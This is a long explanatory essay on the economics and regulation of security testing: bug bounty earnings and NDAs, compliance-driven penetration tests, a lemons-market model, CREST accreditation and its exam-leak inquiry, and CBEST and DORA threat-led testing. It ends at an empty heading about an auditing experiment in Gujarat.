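The client has the final say on payment. Hunters who disagree can ask the platform to mediate, but it generally can't overrule the client. The platform sends the money, so the client doesn't have to deal with foreign currencies and tax systems. It also awards the hunter reputation points. A hunter with a good record is more likely to be invited to private programmes, where fewer people may be competing and the rewards are typically better.

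The platforms charge the companies that run programmes and let hunters take part for free, so they have a commercial reason to keep those companies happy when a dispute arises.

### Who carries the risk

Suppose a hunter spends 40 hours searching a company's website. In this invented example, the hunter has a 20% chance of finding a valid bug, the bounty is $1,000, and there is a 50% chance that someone else reported the bug first. The hunter's expected earnings are:

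0.20 × 0.50 × $1,000 = $100, or $2.50 an hour.

Results vary widely around that average, and nine searches in ten earn nothing. A hunter who does ten searches, or 400 hours of work, has about a 35% chance of earning nothing.

The company gets those 400 hours for an average of $1,000. A consultant who worked at the same speed, with no rivals to report the bug first, would need an average of 200 hours to find one, which would cost $20,000 at $100 an hour. The real difference is smaller, because a consultant can work faster with test accounts and source code, and a company with a bounty must also pay the platform and handle the reports. But the company would have to pay a consultant for unsuccessful searching, while bounty hunters do it unpaid.

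| What happens | Consultant on a day rate | Bounty hunter |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds nothing | Earns the agreed fee | Earns nothing |
| Someone else has already reported the flaw | Earns the agreed fee | Usually earns nothing |
| The client considers the flaw minor | Earns the agreed fee | Earns a smaller bounty, or none |
| The flaw is outside the scope | Earns the agreed fee | Usually earns nothing |

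The same arithmetic can make easy bugs more attractive than hard ones. Suppose the hunter instead spends an hour checking a website for one common flaw, with a 5% chance of finding it, a $200 bounty and a 70% chance that someone else got there first. The expected earnings are 0.05 × 0.30 × $200 = $3. Although the bounty is a fifth of the size and a duplicate is more likely, the hunter can expect to earn more per hour by repeating this check at hundreds of companies than by studying one in depth.

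Companies can counter this by paying much more for serious flaws, and some hunters specialise in them. But higher bounties only work if hunters think they have a reasonable chance of earning them.

### What hunters earn

For *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers in bounty programmes, whose work they described as piecework. The hackers earned money for each bug, under conditions that varied greatly between companies, and lacked the job security and access of in-house security staff.

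The most detailed survey is Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*. They received 159 usable responses to their main questionnaire, mostly by writing to hunters who had a public bug report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd in the first half of 2020. The income figures cover 115 people:

| Yearly income from bounties | Hunters | Share |
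|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 33 | 29% |
| $1,000 to about $30,000 | 57 | 50% |
| About $30,000 to $75,000 | 13 | 11% |
| $75,000 or more | 12 | 10% |

Many of these people were not trying to make a living from bounties. More than half of the respondents spent ten hours a week or less hunting for bugs, and the largest group lived in South Asia, where a few thousand dollars buys more than in the United States. But the survey mostly reached hunters who had succeeded at least once. It missed people who gave up after finding nothing, so the typical person who tries bug hunting probably earns less than the table suggests.

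Earlier research cited by Plantin and Hurel found the same unequal pattern. A few hunters reported bugs often and earned high rewards, while the vast majority reported few bugs and earned little or nothing. Walshe concluded that for significant numbers of hackers, taking part was not viable even in the short term.

HackerOne claimed a community of more than 600,000 hackers in February 2020 and publicised the few who had earned over $1 million, but its co-founder Alex Rice told CSO that 9,650 users had submitted valid reports in 2019, which is under 2% of that community. HackerOne declined to disclose the median income. Katie Moussouris, its former chief policy officer, estimated that only a few hundred people had made more than $100,000 in total on the platform.

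Veena Dubal, a law professor, told CSO that bug bounty hunters should receive at least the minimum wage and overtime pay. Leanna Katz, a postgraduate at Harvard Law School, told CSO that California law probably made them employees. The platforms disagreed. A hunter can choose when to work and which company to test, which looks like self-employment, but has no say over the price or whether a report qualifies.

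### What hunters want from a programme

Akgul and colleagues also studied what affects hunters' choices. They asked 56 hunters to list every factor and reduced the answers to 54. The 159 people in the main survey then rated each factor, and the researchers interviewed 24 hunters about their reasons.

The researchers used a statistical model to compare the ratings. It gives each factor a worth, and the probability that a hunter ranks one factor above another is the first factor's worth divided by the sum of the two. Among the benefits of bug hunting, money had a worth of 0.191, learning new skills 0.170 and reputation 0.048. The model therefore gives money an 80% chance of ranking above reputation (0.191 ÷ 0.239).

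This was surprising because earlier researchers had suspected that reputation might matter as much as payment. It also marks a change from the Bugtraq years, when hackers published flaws under their own names to get credit. Hunters still wanted to read others' published reports, but mainly to learn from them.

When choosing a programme, hunters cared most about its scope. A wide scope gives them more places to look and reduces the chance that everyone is searching the same page. Their biggest complaint was slow or missing replies, followed by responses they considered unfair. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment of a bug. Five suspected that some companies cheated hunters to avoid paying, though the interviews can't show how often that happens. Nine interviewees partly blamed hunters for poor communication, saying they sometimes wrote unclear reports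 or behaved rudely.

These disputes can also make the client less secure. Two hunters said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument about scope. The client then has no record of the flaw and remains exposed to it.

### The work left to the client

Plantin and Hurel of the London School of Economics interviewed 13 people who had managed bounty programmes at ten organisations. Platforms handled payments and invitations, but the managers still had a lot of work to do.

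Programme managers had to attract good hunters, which was hard for companies without a famous name. Some recruited through chat groups and universities, or trained hunters to understand a complicated product. Managers also received large numbers of worthless reports, which they called "noise". Machine-written reports later made that problem much worse, and some organisations closed their programmes in 2026. Hiring the platform's triage team helped, but managers had to teach the triagers about the product and sometimes to be polite to hunters.

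Once a valid report arrived, the manager had to find the engineers responsible for the faulty product and persuade them to fix it. Some engineers denied that the flaw was serious or insisted that it belonged to another team. One manager fought to get developers to accept a 90-day deadline. Angry people shouted at another company's team so often that the company sent the whole team on a conflict-resolution course created by a former FBI hostage negotiator.

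Most managers nevertheless enjoyed the job, especially meeting hackers, and did not want the platform to take over those relationships. The researchers found some interviewees through customer testimonials on the platforms' websites, so satisfied clients may be overrepresented. Even so, the interviews show that running a bounty program costs much more than the rewards. A company that budgets only for bounties and platform fees may not have enough staff time to fix the flaws that hackers report.

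### Paying for silence

The strongest criticism of the platforms concerns NDAs. Jonathan Leitschuh found a serious flaw in the Mac version of Zoom, the video-calling program, and the flaw affected millions of users. Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd on condition that he sign an NDA. He refused and gave the company 90 days to fix the flaw. When it missed the deadline, he published his research, and Zoom fixed the problem after a lot of bad press.

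CSO used this case to argue that platforms had begun selling silence to their clients. NDAs for private programmes barred hunters from mentioning that the programme existed, and those who did could lose access to the platform. The agreements did not necessarily require the company to fix the flaw by a particular date.

Some companies also made legal protection depend on secrecy. Researchers want a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to sue them or report them to the police if they follow its rules. At the time of CSO's investigation, PayPal offered safe harbour only to researchers who reported flaws through its private programme on HackerOne. They could publish nothing without PayPal's written approval, and PayPal alone decided whether they had followed the rules.

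Moussouris told CSO that the commercial platforms were "perverting the entire ecosystem". She had helped write ISO 29147, an international standard for handling vulnerability reports, and argued that a compulsory NDA conflicted with the standard because it exists partly to inform the people a flaw affects. She had financial interests on both sides, since she ran a consultancy that advised on bounties and stood to make money if HackerOne went public.

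Rice replied that a private programme let a company start with a few trusted hackers, which he thought was right for some organisations that had legal or regulatory worries about inviting everyone at once. There is also a good case for keeping a flaw secret for a limited time. One manager told Plantin and Hurel that the company warned its customers first and published after 90 days, because publishing earlier would have exposed customers who had not yet installed the fix.

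Neither defence justifies an NDA with no end date. Once customers have had time to install a patch, secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation, and if the company never releases one, users remain exposed without knowing it. A deadline like the 90 days that Leitschuh set would protect users in both cases.

It is hard to tell how often companies use NDAs to hide flaws. The known cases come from people like Leitschuh, who turned down the money and so remained free to speak. Hunters who accepted the terms can't describe what happened next, so a small number of public complaints is weak evidence that the practice is rare.

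Safe harbour matters to hunters. Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 of them, and eight recalled legal action against someone in their field. Sixteen considered programmes without a safe harbour risky, and six would not consider joining one. Platforms helped make safe harbour common. HackerOne also said it would expel clients who took unreasonable action against hunters, and in 2020 the online voting company Voatz became the first customer it removed.

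### Bounties in place of staff

In Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs*, Moussouris also argued that companies should attract and keep security workers instead of "outsourcing at higher and higher rates" for small pieces of work. If bug prices rise far enough, a skilled engineer may earn more by finding a company's flaws from outside than by preventing them as an employee. Ellis and Stevens made the related argument that a badly designed bounty lets a company release unfinished software quickly and rely on workers in insecure jobs to find its faults.

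The low earnings in the surveys suggest that few engineers would give up a salary for bounties. Several of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed kept a full-time job because bounty income was so unreliable. The greater danger is probably that managers see bounties as a cheap substitute for hiring security staff.

Outside hunters find flaws that a company's own staff miss. A study of the bounty programmes for the Chromium and Firefox browser projects found significant differences between the types of flaw that outsiders and internal teams discovered. Attackers exploited a mix that differed from both, and the researchers recommended paying hunters to concentrate on the flaws that attackers were likely to use. On this evidence, a bounty doesn't direct hunters to the most dangerous flaws unless the company pays more for them.

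A bounty can't fully replace a penetration test either, because the two differ legally as well as in what they cover. If a consultant under contract finds customers' personal data, the law treats it much as if an employee had found it, according to CSO. Joan Antokol, a specialist in European data protection law, warned that the same find by an unvetted hunter could count as a data breach that the company must report to regulators. The platforms considered this risk small, and Rice guessed that bounties had triggered only a handful of such reports in 2019, if any. Antokol thought that vetting hunters properly might remove the duty to report. But vetting would also make a programme less open to the strangers whose numbers are its main advantage.

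## How compliance rules made cheap penetration tests common, 2004–2025

In December 2004, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS) gave businesses a new reason to hire penetration testers. Its twelve requirements, which included a yearly penetration test, applied to every bank, merchant and service provider that stored, processed or transmitted card data.

A shop can accept cards only through a contract with a bank, and the bank must follow the card companies' rules, so in practice the standard became a condition of taking cards. It also spread to suppliers, because businesses had to write it into their contracts with any company that had access to their card data. A small web-hosting firm that had never dealt with Visa might therefore need a penetration test to keep a customer. These contracts also had to let the card industry carry out a full security review after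 a break-in.

### What the card rules require

The original rule on penetration tests was a single sentence that required companies to test their networks and applications at least once a year and after any significant change, such as adding a web server. It did not specify who should do the work, how long it should take, what methods to use or what to do about the findings.

Visa and four other card companies then formed the PCI Security Standards Council to manage the standard. In 2008, the Council addressed some of these questions in a short supplement, *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing*. A company could use its own employee if that person was an experienced tester and worked separately from the people who managed the system. It could limit the test to the computers that handled card data if it had isolated them from the rest of its network. The Council set no requirements for the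 report, but recommended keeping the results for the assessor, who checks compliance with the standard. It also declined to define a "significant" change, because that depended on how each company had arranged its network.

This flexibility made sense for a rule that applied to businesses of every size, but it also showed companies how to spend as little as possible. Rapid7 (2011), a security company that offered training courses, told its blog readers that they didn't have to hire a consultant and that a training certificate should satisfy the assessor as proof of the tester's skill. A former assessor recalled in Tenable's *Committing to the 12-Step Program of PCI DSS* that clients often asked "where does it say that?" and were determined to do only what the text required.

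The Council tightened the rule in the third version of the standard, in 2013. Tenable explained that companies now had to document a testing method based on industry-accepted approaches and test everything around their card data from inside and outside the network. Version 4.0 moved the rule from Requirement 11.3 to 11.4 but left it largely the same, according to GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing*, a vendor's guide to the changes. The last of that version's requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025, as Tenable's *PCI DSS v4.0 Overview* (2024) sets out.

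In the current edition of its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the PCI Security Standards Council explains that a scan alone doesn't qualify as a penetration test, and neither does a test that only tries to exploit what a scan has found. It calls penetration testing "a highly manual process" and warns that when a test finds nothing, the usual reason is a weak tester, not a secure company. But these warnings appear in a guidance column beside the rules, which set no minimum number of days for a test and name no qualification that a tester must hold.

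In some respects, the rules for scans are stricter:

| | Quarterly external scan | Yearly penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may do it** | Only a scanning company the Council has approved | Any qualified employee or outside firm that is independent of the system's managers |
| **What the company must achieve** | A passing scan, as the Council defines it | No pass mark, but it must correct exploitable flaws according to its own assessment of the risk |
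| **What follows** | Further scans until the company passes | A repeat test to check the corrections |

The Council therefore approves the companies that run the cheap automated scans, but not the people who do the expensive manual penetration tests. This is probably partly because a scan produces a standard result, so a central body can set a pass mark for it. The Council notes that a penetration test isn't truly a "test", because nobody can pass or fail it.

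An assessor checks compliance by reading the scope of work and the results and by interviewing staff. From these, the assessor can tell whether a test took place, covered the right systems and led to repairs, but not what a better tester would have found.

### SOC 2 and the customer's questionnaire

The card rules don't apply to a software supplier that never handles card data, but its business customers may ask for a SOC 2 report. In this report, an accounting firm judges the supplier's security controls against criteria written by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants.

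SOC 2 does not require a penetration test, though many suppliers assume it does. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires a company to evaluate whether its controls exist and work. The AICPA adds "points of focus" to help companies apply each criterion, and one of them suggests using a variety of evaluations, such as penetration tests, internal audits and independent certification. According to *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a summary by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, a company doesn't have to address every point, as long as it and its auditor conclude that it broadly meets the criteria. According to Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023), the AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged.

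A recent penetration test report is convenient evidence to give an auditor. A supplier without one must persuade the auditor, and perhaps each customer, that its other checks are good enough. Large customers also send their suppliers security questionnaires. If the only question about penetration testing is whether the supplier has a test every year, the supplier can truthfully answer yes whether the test took two days or six weeks.

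Sellers have noticed this demand. HackerOne, for example, offers to match its AI red-teaming reports to SOC 2. But suppliers buy these tests largely out of custom and convenience, so SOC 2's effect on the amount of testing is harder to trace than that of the card rules.

### Two days and a template

A small online retailer might need a penetration test report before its yearly payment card assessment. With 20 machines in scope, it might buy two days of work, one for testing and one for writing the report.

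The tester starts an automated scanner. In its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), the PCI Security Standards Council said a scan usually takes several seconds to several minutes per machine. At five minutes each, 20 machines take 100 minutes. The tester spends the rest of the day checking the most serious results for false alarms. The next day, the tester pastes the scanner's descriptions and suggested fixes into the firm's standard template, under a cover page that reads "Penetration Test Report".

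In a checkbox test, a retailer gets a document to show its assessor, and the testing firm can sell almost the same document to the next client.

Suppose the retailer's customers view their orders at a web address that ends in the order number. Anyone who changes the number can see a stranger's name, address and purchases. The scanner will probably miss this flaw, because the page loads normally and doesn't match any known vulnerability. A person trying to break in might find it within minutes. They might also notice that a password left on an unimportant machine opens the customer database, the kind of chain a penetration test is supposed to uncover.

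A short test can still be a good one. The Council, which sets the rules but doesn't sell tests, said in 2015 that a penetration test might take days or weeks, depending on its scope and the size of the system. Two days of skilled work on one small website could be reasonable. Price and duration are therefore only rough guides to quality, and to judge a test, a buyer would have to know what the tester did.

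The sources also contain no reliable count of how many tests are of this kind. In 2015, seven years after first trying to explain the difference between scans and penetration tests, the Council acknowledged that people in the industry still confused them. It was still explaining the difference to merchants in its *ASV Resource Guide* (2024), which compared a scan to turning a doorknob and a penetration test to picking the lock. This suggests the problem has persisted, but doesn't show how large it is.

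Many companies did not meet even the minimum. SecurityWeek reported that only 33% of the companies in a Verizon study passed all the testing procedures for Requirement 11 in 2014, down from 40% the year before. It was the only requirement on which compliance fell. Requirement 11 also covers scans and monitoring networks for intruders, so the figures don't show how many companies failed because of their penetration tests.

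### Haroon Meer's case against good tests

In 2011 Haroon Meer, the founder of the security company Thinkst, gave a talk at the 44Con conference in London that became one of the best-known criticisms of penetration testing. He published the slides with notes as *Penetration Testing considered Harmful Today* (2012). Meer argued that even good testers with a sensible scope often left their clients exposed. Checkbox tests were not his main concern, and he expressly set aside cases in which the client hired incompetent testers or allowed them to attack only two addresses.

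Meer's main evidence was an informal poll about zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. He asked friends in the industry how many good zero-days they would need to get from the internet to a typical client's most valuable data. He had guessed three, but almost everyone said one. Many of these clients had been buying tests for years. Although people who break into computers for a living may overestimate their own abilities, the people he asked knew those networks best.

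An ordinary penetration test leaves no time to develop a zero-day. Meer quoted an estimate by Dave Aitel, another security specialist, that developing one takes about 450 hours, or more than eleven 40-hour weeks. A determined attacker could buy one instead. Dino Dai Zovi, who had helped hold up the "NO MORE FREE BUGS" sign, estimated the price at $5,000 to $10,000. A tester who happens to have a zero-day can use it, but the client learns about only that one and remains exposed to the rest.

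Meer complained that testers had come to imitate one another instead of real attackers. Attackers often broke in through web browsers, yet test reports concentrated on server scans. One team might get in with a zero-day, another with a reused password and a third with a deceptive email. Each would accurately report its own route but omit the other two, and the client could be satisfied with any of the three reports.

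Meer also said that some testers responded to the break-ins at Sony, Lockheed and the security company RSA by asking on Twitter when the victims had last had a penetration test. He thought this was misleading, because attackers could have broken into any of the testers' own clients, including one they had tested the month before.

As a remedy, he proposed giving the tester five cards, each exchangeable for control of one machine, as if the tester had used a zero-day on it. The number of cards would depend on the budget of the attackers the client was worried about. The client would then learn how much damage an intruder could do after getting in, without paying anyone to spend 450 hours on the first step.

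SensePost's *Pentesting in the spotlight* (2012), a reply from a firm that made much of its money from testing, welcomed the cards but asked why Meer had stopped at zero-days, since a dishonest administrator or a compromised supplier could do as much harm. SensePost also denied that many people presented testing as the solution to insecurity. It compared a security test to a cholesterol test, which doesn't prevent heart attacks but helps a patient decide on treatment and check whether it is working. This is a good defence of testing for clients who act on the results, but it is less convincing for those who only want to show an assessor that the test took place.

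Val Smith (2012) was harsher than Meer, replying on the Dailydave mailing list that standard penetration tests were "nearly useless" for big business, and that real testing was expensive and took a long time. Smith had a commercial interest in this view, since his team simulated attacks by specific adversaries. Schneier (2007), in *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, had rejected both the claim that regular tests are essential and the claim that they are a waste of money.

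The tests sold well even though many practitioners had doubts about them. Meer suggested that this was because customers had already budgeted for them and because a test always produced some result, which made everyone feel they were doing something. He also thought the trade had become a "market for lemons".

### Buyers who can't tell good tests from bad

The phrase comes from a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof about used cars. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but the buyer does not. Buyers therefore offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse, and buyers lower their offers again.

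Penetration tests fit this description in one important respect. *Debunking Myths*, an article by the security vendor Security Compass, lists questions that clients should be able to answer after a test, such as how skilled the testers were, what they would have done with five more days, and whether another firm would have found the same flaws. In the vendor's experience, most clients could not answer them.

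Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thorough test costs the testing firm $12,000 and is worth $20,000 to the buyer, while a shallow test costs the firm $3,000 and is worth $4,000. If buyers could tell them apart, firms could sell both at a profit, and most buyers would do better to choose the thorough test, which creates $8,000 of value beyond its cost, compared with $1,000 for the shallow one.

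Now suppose that buyers can't tell them apart but know what share of tests are thorough. If that share is *q*, an average test is worth:

$20,000 × *q* + $4,000 × (1 − *q*) = $4,000 + $16,000 × *q*

A buyer won't pay more than this, and a thorough tester can't accept less than $12,000. The two meet when *q* is one half.

| Share of tests that are thorough | Most a buyer will pay | What thorough testers do |
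|---|---|---|
| 70% | $15,200 | Stay |
| 50% | $12,000 | Just cover their costs |
| 40% | $10,400 | Leave |
| None | $4,000 | Have already left |

Once the share falls below half, thorough testers leave and buyers are left with shallow tests at $3,000 to $4,000. Every buyer would have preferred a thorough test at $12,000, and every thorough tester would have sold one for slightly more, but they can't trade because buyers can't check whether a test is thorough.

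A market that starts above one half isn't safe either. At a price of $15,200, a thorough tester makes $3,200 per job and a shallow one makes $12,200. This difference encourages new firms to offer shallow tests and existing ones to test less thoroughly, and each firm that does so lowers the average.

The model leaves out some things that help good testers stay in business. Clients talk to each other, large companies employ people who can read a report critically, and a tester who finds a serious flaw can demonstrate it. But reputation works less well in this trade than in most, because reports are usually confidential and a client who received a poor test may not find out until someone breaks in.

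### Buyers who only want the certificate

Some companies buy penetration tests mainly to get a report that the assessor will accept. If a shallow test provides one, they have no reason to pay for more, unlike the buyers in Akerlof's model, who want a good car.

Suppose that buyers in the same market can now judge every test perfectly, and that the assessor accepts both thorough and shallow tests. A thorough test costs $9,000 more than a shallow one and prevents $16,000 more harm, but much of that harm would fall on others, such as cardholders and the banks that must replace stolen cards. If the company would bear only half of it, paying the extra $9,000 would save the company just $8,000. It therefore buys the shallow test, even though the thorough one would be better for everyone taken together.

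In this example, a company will choose the thorough test only if it bears more than $9,000 of the $16,000, or about 56%. Better information about testers doesn't change this, and may even help the company find the cheapest firm whose reports the assessor will accept.

Both problems produce a market full of cheap tests, so they can look the same from outside, but they call for different remedies. Accreditation helps when buyers want good tests but can't recognise them, because a trusted body examines testers and publishes a list of the competent ones. If buyers only want the certificate, the requirements for earning it have to change. An assessor could reject thin reports, or a regulator could help design the test, as some financial regulators now do in threat-led testing. Fines or legal liability after a breach would also make companies bear more of the harm, and making assessors liable would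 give them a reason to read reports more carefully.

Both kinds of buyer appear in the evidence. The clients in Security Compass's account didn't know what they had bought, while those who asked the former assessor "where does it say that?" knew exactly what they were doing. A single company may also be both kinds of buyer, if its security staff want a thorough test but can't identify a good tester, and its finance department only wants to pass the assessment.

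The card rules probably made certificate-buying more common, because they created customers who would not otherwise have bought a test. They may also have made it even harder for careful buyers to find a good testing firm, because more firms offer the cheapest acceptable test when thousands of companies ask for it.

### The case for a minimum

The best defence of the card rules is that many of those new customers would otherwise have had no test at all. Attackers routinely look for internet-facing machines that lack the latest security updates, and even a basic scan can find many of them. A cheap test does some good if it leads a shop to update its server, even if the shop bought the test only because the rules required it.

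A tester can't make a client repair flaws, but the current standard requires companies to correct the exploitable flaws a tester finds, have the corrections tested, and keep records of both for at least a year. The company still decides how serious each flaw is, which leaves it some room to avoid repairs. The standard also requires companies that host several customers' card systems on shared computers to let those customers run their own tests or give them evidence of an equivalent one. Without this rule, some customers might have been unable to test those systems.

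But a minimum requirement may also lead some companies that would have bought a thorough test to buy a cheap one instead, because it satisfies the assessor and their competitors do the same. Their directors may then feel safer than they should. Meer believed that most boards thought they had security under control because they paid people like him, and had no idea how exposed they were.

With the invented figures, a company that had no test and now buys a shallow one gains $1,000, which is the test's value minus the cost of carrying it out. When a company replaces a thorough test with a shallow one, $7,000 of value is lost. The rule therefore does more good than harm only if it brings in more than seven new companies for each one that switches from a thorough test to a shallow one.

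The true ratio is unknown, but the rule probably helped small merchants and suppliers with no security staff the most, because testing had been rarest among them. It helped least at large companies that already bought serious tests. The main risk there was that a finance director would notice that the assessor accepted much cheaper tests and switch to those.

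## Accreditation and regulator-designed tests, 2006–2025

In 2006, the British security industry founded CREST, a non-profit body, to help buyers who couldn't recognise a good test. CREST examines testers and accredits their firms. Tests were also shallow because some buyers only wanted a certificate. The Bank of England addressed this problem in 2014, when it began to oversee tests of large financial firms.

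### What a certificate covers

| Scheme | What it certifies | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **CHECK** | A firm and the people who lead its tests, for British government systems and critical infrastructure | Whether the NCSC will review this particular report |
| **CREST membership** | A firm | Who will do the work, and how thoroughly |
| **CREST exams** | A person, in a specialism such as web applications | Whether the client has bought enough of that person's time |
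| **OSCP** | A person who has passed a practical exam | The same |

CREST's *Code of Ethics* (2023) defines a member company as one that has passed CREST's requirements, agreed to its code of conduct and paid any fees. The OSCP, an exam from the training company OffSec, gives candidates about a day to break into machines on a practice network and another day to write a report. Such an exam is hard to pass by memorising a textbook, so passing it is decent evidence that a person can do the work.

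None of these certificates sets a minimum length for a test. An accredited firm can sell a small retailer the same two-day test as an unaccredited one, and a skilled tester with one day to attack 20 machines will still rely mostly on a scanner. Accreditation helps buyers avoid incompetent firms, but a competent firm can still sell a shallow test. Under CHECK, the NCSC also samples firms' reports, so it can see what they delivered.

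### The leaked exam files

A buyer who relies on a certificate also has to trust its issuer. In August 2020, CREST learned that someone had posted hundreds of files to GitHub and Dropbox, some with the branding of NCC Group, a large British testing firm and CREST member. The files appeared to include "cheat sheets" for two CREST exams, one on infrastructure and one on web applications. CREST suspended both exams for up to a month to review their contents, according to sources quoted in Vumetric's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020), a copy of a story from The Register.

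The chair of CREST's British arm, a director at NCC Group, stepped aside from the inquiry. CREST appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, who interviewed 22 people in confidence. Muncaster (2021) reported in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that 25 of about 400 files contained material of concern, and that NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code of conduct and confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. An employee had improperly discussed the exams, and another person had written notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer and imposed new requirements on it, but did not expel it.

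CREST found no sign that any candidate had used the material to gain an advantage. NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and stressed that the activities had not continued after 2014. Nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021).

These findings describe a limited breach that was several years old, but outsiders can't easily check them. CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential because it contained information given in confidence. The decision angered many in the trade, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). The panel that considered the report and made recommendations consisted of NCC Group's industry peers, elected by CREST's members.

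CREST's president, Ian Glover, told Muncaster that every member paid the same fee to avoid conflicts of interest. Equal fees gave CREST less reason to favour a large member, but the panel still represented firms that might face the same penalties. Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that the industry lacked ways to hold certification bodies to account.

### A CBEST test, from the first letter to the repairs

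Accreditation does not help when a client does not want a thorough test. CBEST, the British scheme for threat-led testing, takes some of the important decisions away from the client. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that regulators can ask a firm to participate as part of routine supervision or after an incident. A firm can also volunteer.

A bank chosen by the regulators receives a letter and has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. The bank forms a control group, a few senior people who run the test and keep it secret from everyone else, including the staff who watch for intruders. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulator then identifies the services it wants tested, such as those whose failure could threaten financial stability or seriously harm customers. The bank proposes the computer systems behind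 each service and explains its choice. The two sides agree on what the testers should try to do, such as steal data, alter it or take a system out of action. The bank also hires two accredited providers, one to gather intelligence and one to attack. This first phase takes about six weeks.

The intelligence provider spends about ten weeks studying the bank as an attacker would. It looks for exposed servers and leaked documents, and avoids direct contact with the bank that might alert the defenders. Real attackers may have months to prepare, so the bank makes up for the shorter time by supplying information about its systems and recent incidents. The provider profiles the most likely attackers and writes scenarios based on real cases. It must also consider malicious employees and compromised suppliers, which SensePost had accused Meer of leaving out. The regulator comments on the scenarios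 at a three-hour workshop, and the provider must take those comments into account before finalizing its reports.

The penetration testing phase takes about 14 weeks, including planning and review. The testers attack the bank's live systems unless a legal or ethical obstacle prevents it, and usually report progress weekly to the control group and the regulator. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test what lies beyond. Meer's five cards would have worked in much the same way. The regulator must agree to any leg-up, and the testers record it in their report.

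The testers usually deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing. They also interview the defenders to assess how well they detected and handled the attack. At a review workshop, the testers show how far they got in each scenario and say what they think they could have achieved with more time. Security Compass had found that most clients couldn't say what the testers in an ordinary test could have achieved with more time.

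A CBEST test takes nine to twelve months on average and has no pass or fail result. The bank writes a repair plan, the regulator comments on it, and supervisors track the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer if necessary. Regulators also share anonymised findings with firms that did not take part.

### DORA makes the tests compulsory

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes threat-led testing compulsory for selected financial firms. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) covers the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. The banks the ECB selects must undergo a test at least every three years, though the ECB can change the frequency.

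The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and requires at least 12 weeks of active attack. The intelligence provider must come from outside the firm. Large banks supervised by the ECB must use external testers. Other firms selected for testing can use their own staff, but must hire external testers for every third test. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal.

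Once the authority notifies a bank, the bank has three months to submit its initial plans and six to submit a detailed scope, according to the National Law Review. The bank chooses which critical functions to test, whereas in Britain the regulators choose which services are tested. But a test manager from the authority must approve the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and can object to the bank's choice of testers. After the attack, the testers and defenders review it together step by step.

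The authority then issues an attestation, which certifies that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure. If a bank breaks the rules, for example by letting its defenders know about the test, the ECB can refuse the attestation, or end the test and require a new test.

### What a supervisor changes, and at what cost

The invented figures from the card market help to show why it matters who reads the report. A company that bore half the harm gained $1,000 by choosing a shallow test, because it saved $9,000 on the price and gave up $8,000 of protection. Now suppose a regulator rejects a share *p* of shallow reports and makes those companies buy a thorough test as well. Each rejected company has wasted the $3,000 it spent on the shallow test. Choosing the shallow test is worthwhile only if:

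$1,000 × (1 − *p*) > $3,000 × *p*

This holds only when *p* is below 25%. A company that bears a quarter of the harm gains $5,000 from an accepted shallow test, so the regulator would have to reject more than 62.5% of shallow reports to change the company's choice. A regulator therefore must be able to recognise a shallow report, but it doesn't have to catch every one, especially if it can also fine the company.

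CBEST regulators have cyber specialists who can assess the testers' work, and they comment on drafts. But banks must remove server names, command lines and other technical details from the test report before sharing it. This probably makes it easier for the regulator to judge whether the testers covered every scenario than whether they did so skilfully.

The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank excluded vulnerable systems, warned its defenders, manipulated the report or pressed them for a good result. The bank must tell the regulator if it suspects the testing provider of using underqualified staff. These duties should deter some cheating, but a provider that reports a client may lose that client and frighten off others.

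Threat-led tests are also expensive. *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, BAUER GROUP's guide to the rules, puts a typical budget at €150,000 to €500,000. The guide cites no source for this, and BAUER GROUP does not have to take these tests itself, but the range is plausible. Three testers working for 12 weeks would spend 180 person-days, compared with two for the small retailer's test. At an assumed €1,000 a day, that comes to €180,000 before the bank pays for intelligence or its own staff's time.

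Testers who attack live systems can crash them or expose data. The Commission wants the authorities to require these tests only where they are justified, so a small retailer is unlikely to face one. It also lets a firm use providers who don't meet all the criteria if the firm can show that no qualified ones are available and manages the extra risk.

There is less evidence on how well the tests work. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* cited 469 successful attack tactics across 13 CBESTs, or about 36 per test, but called the tests "limited point in time assessments". He wanted firms to combine them with their own automated checks. By that count, the testers often got past the defences, but there is no comparison group to show how many of those weaknesses an ordinary test would have found, or whether the firms became safer.

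A firm can also use the method voluntarily. CREST's guidance for threat-led tests in finance allows for tests with no regulator involved. The firm can get the same intelligence work and the same kind of attack, but no outside authority can reject a poor report.

### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

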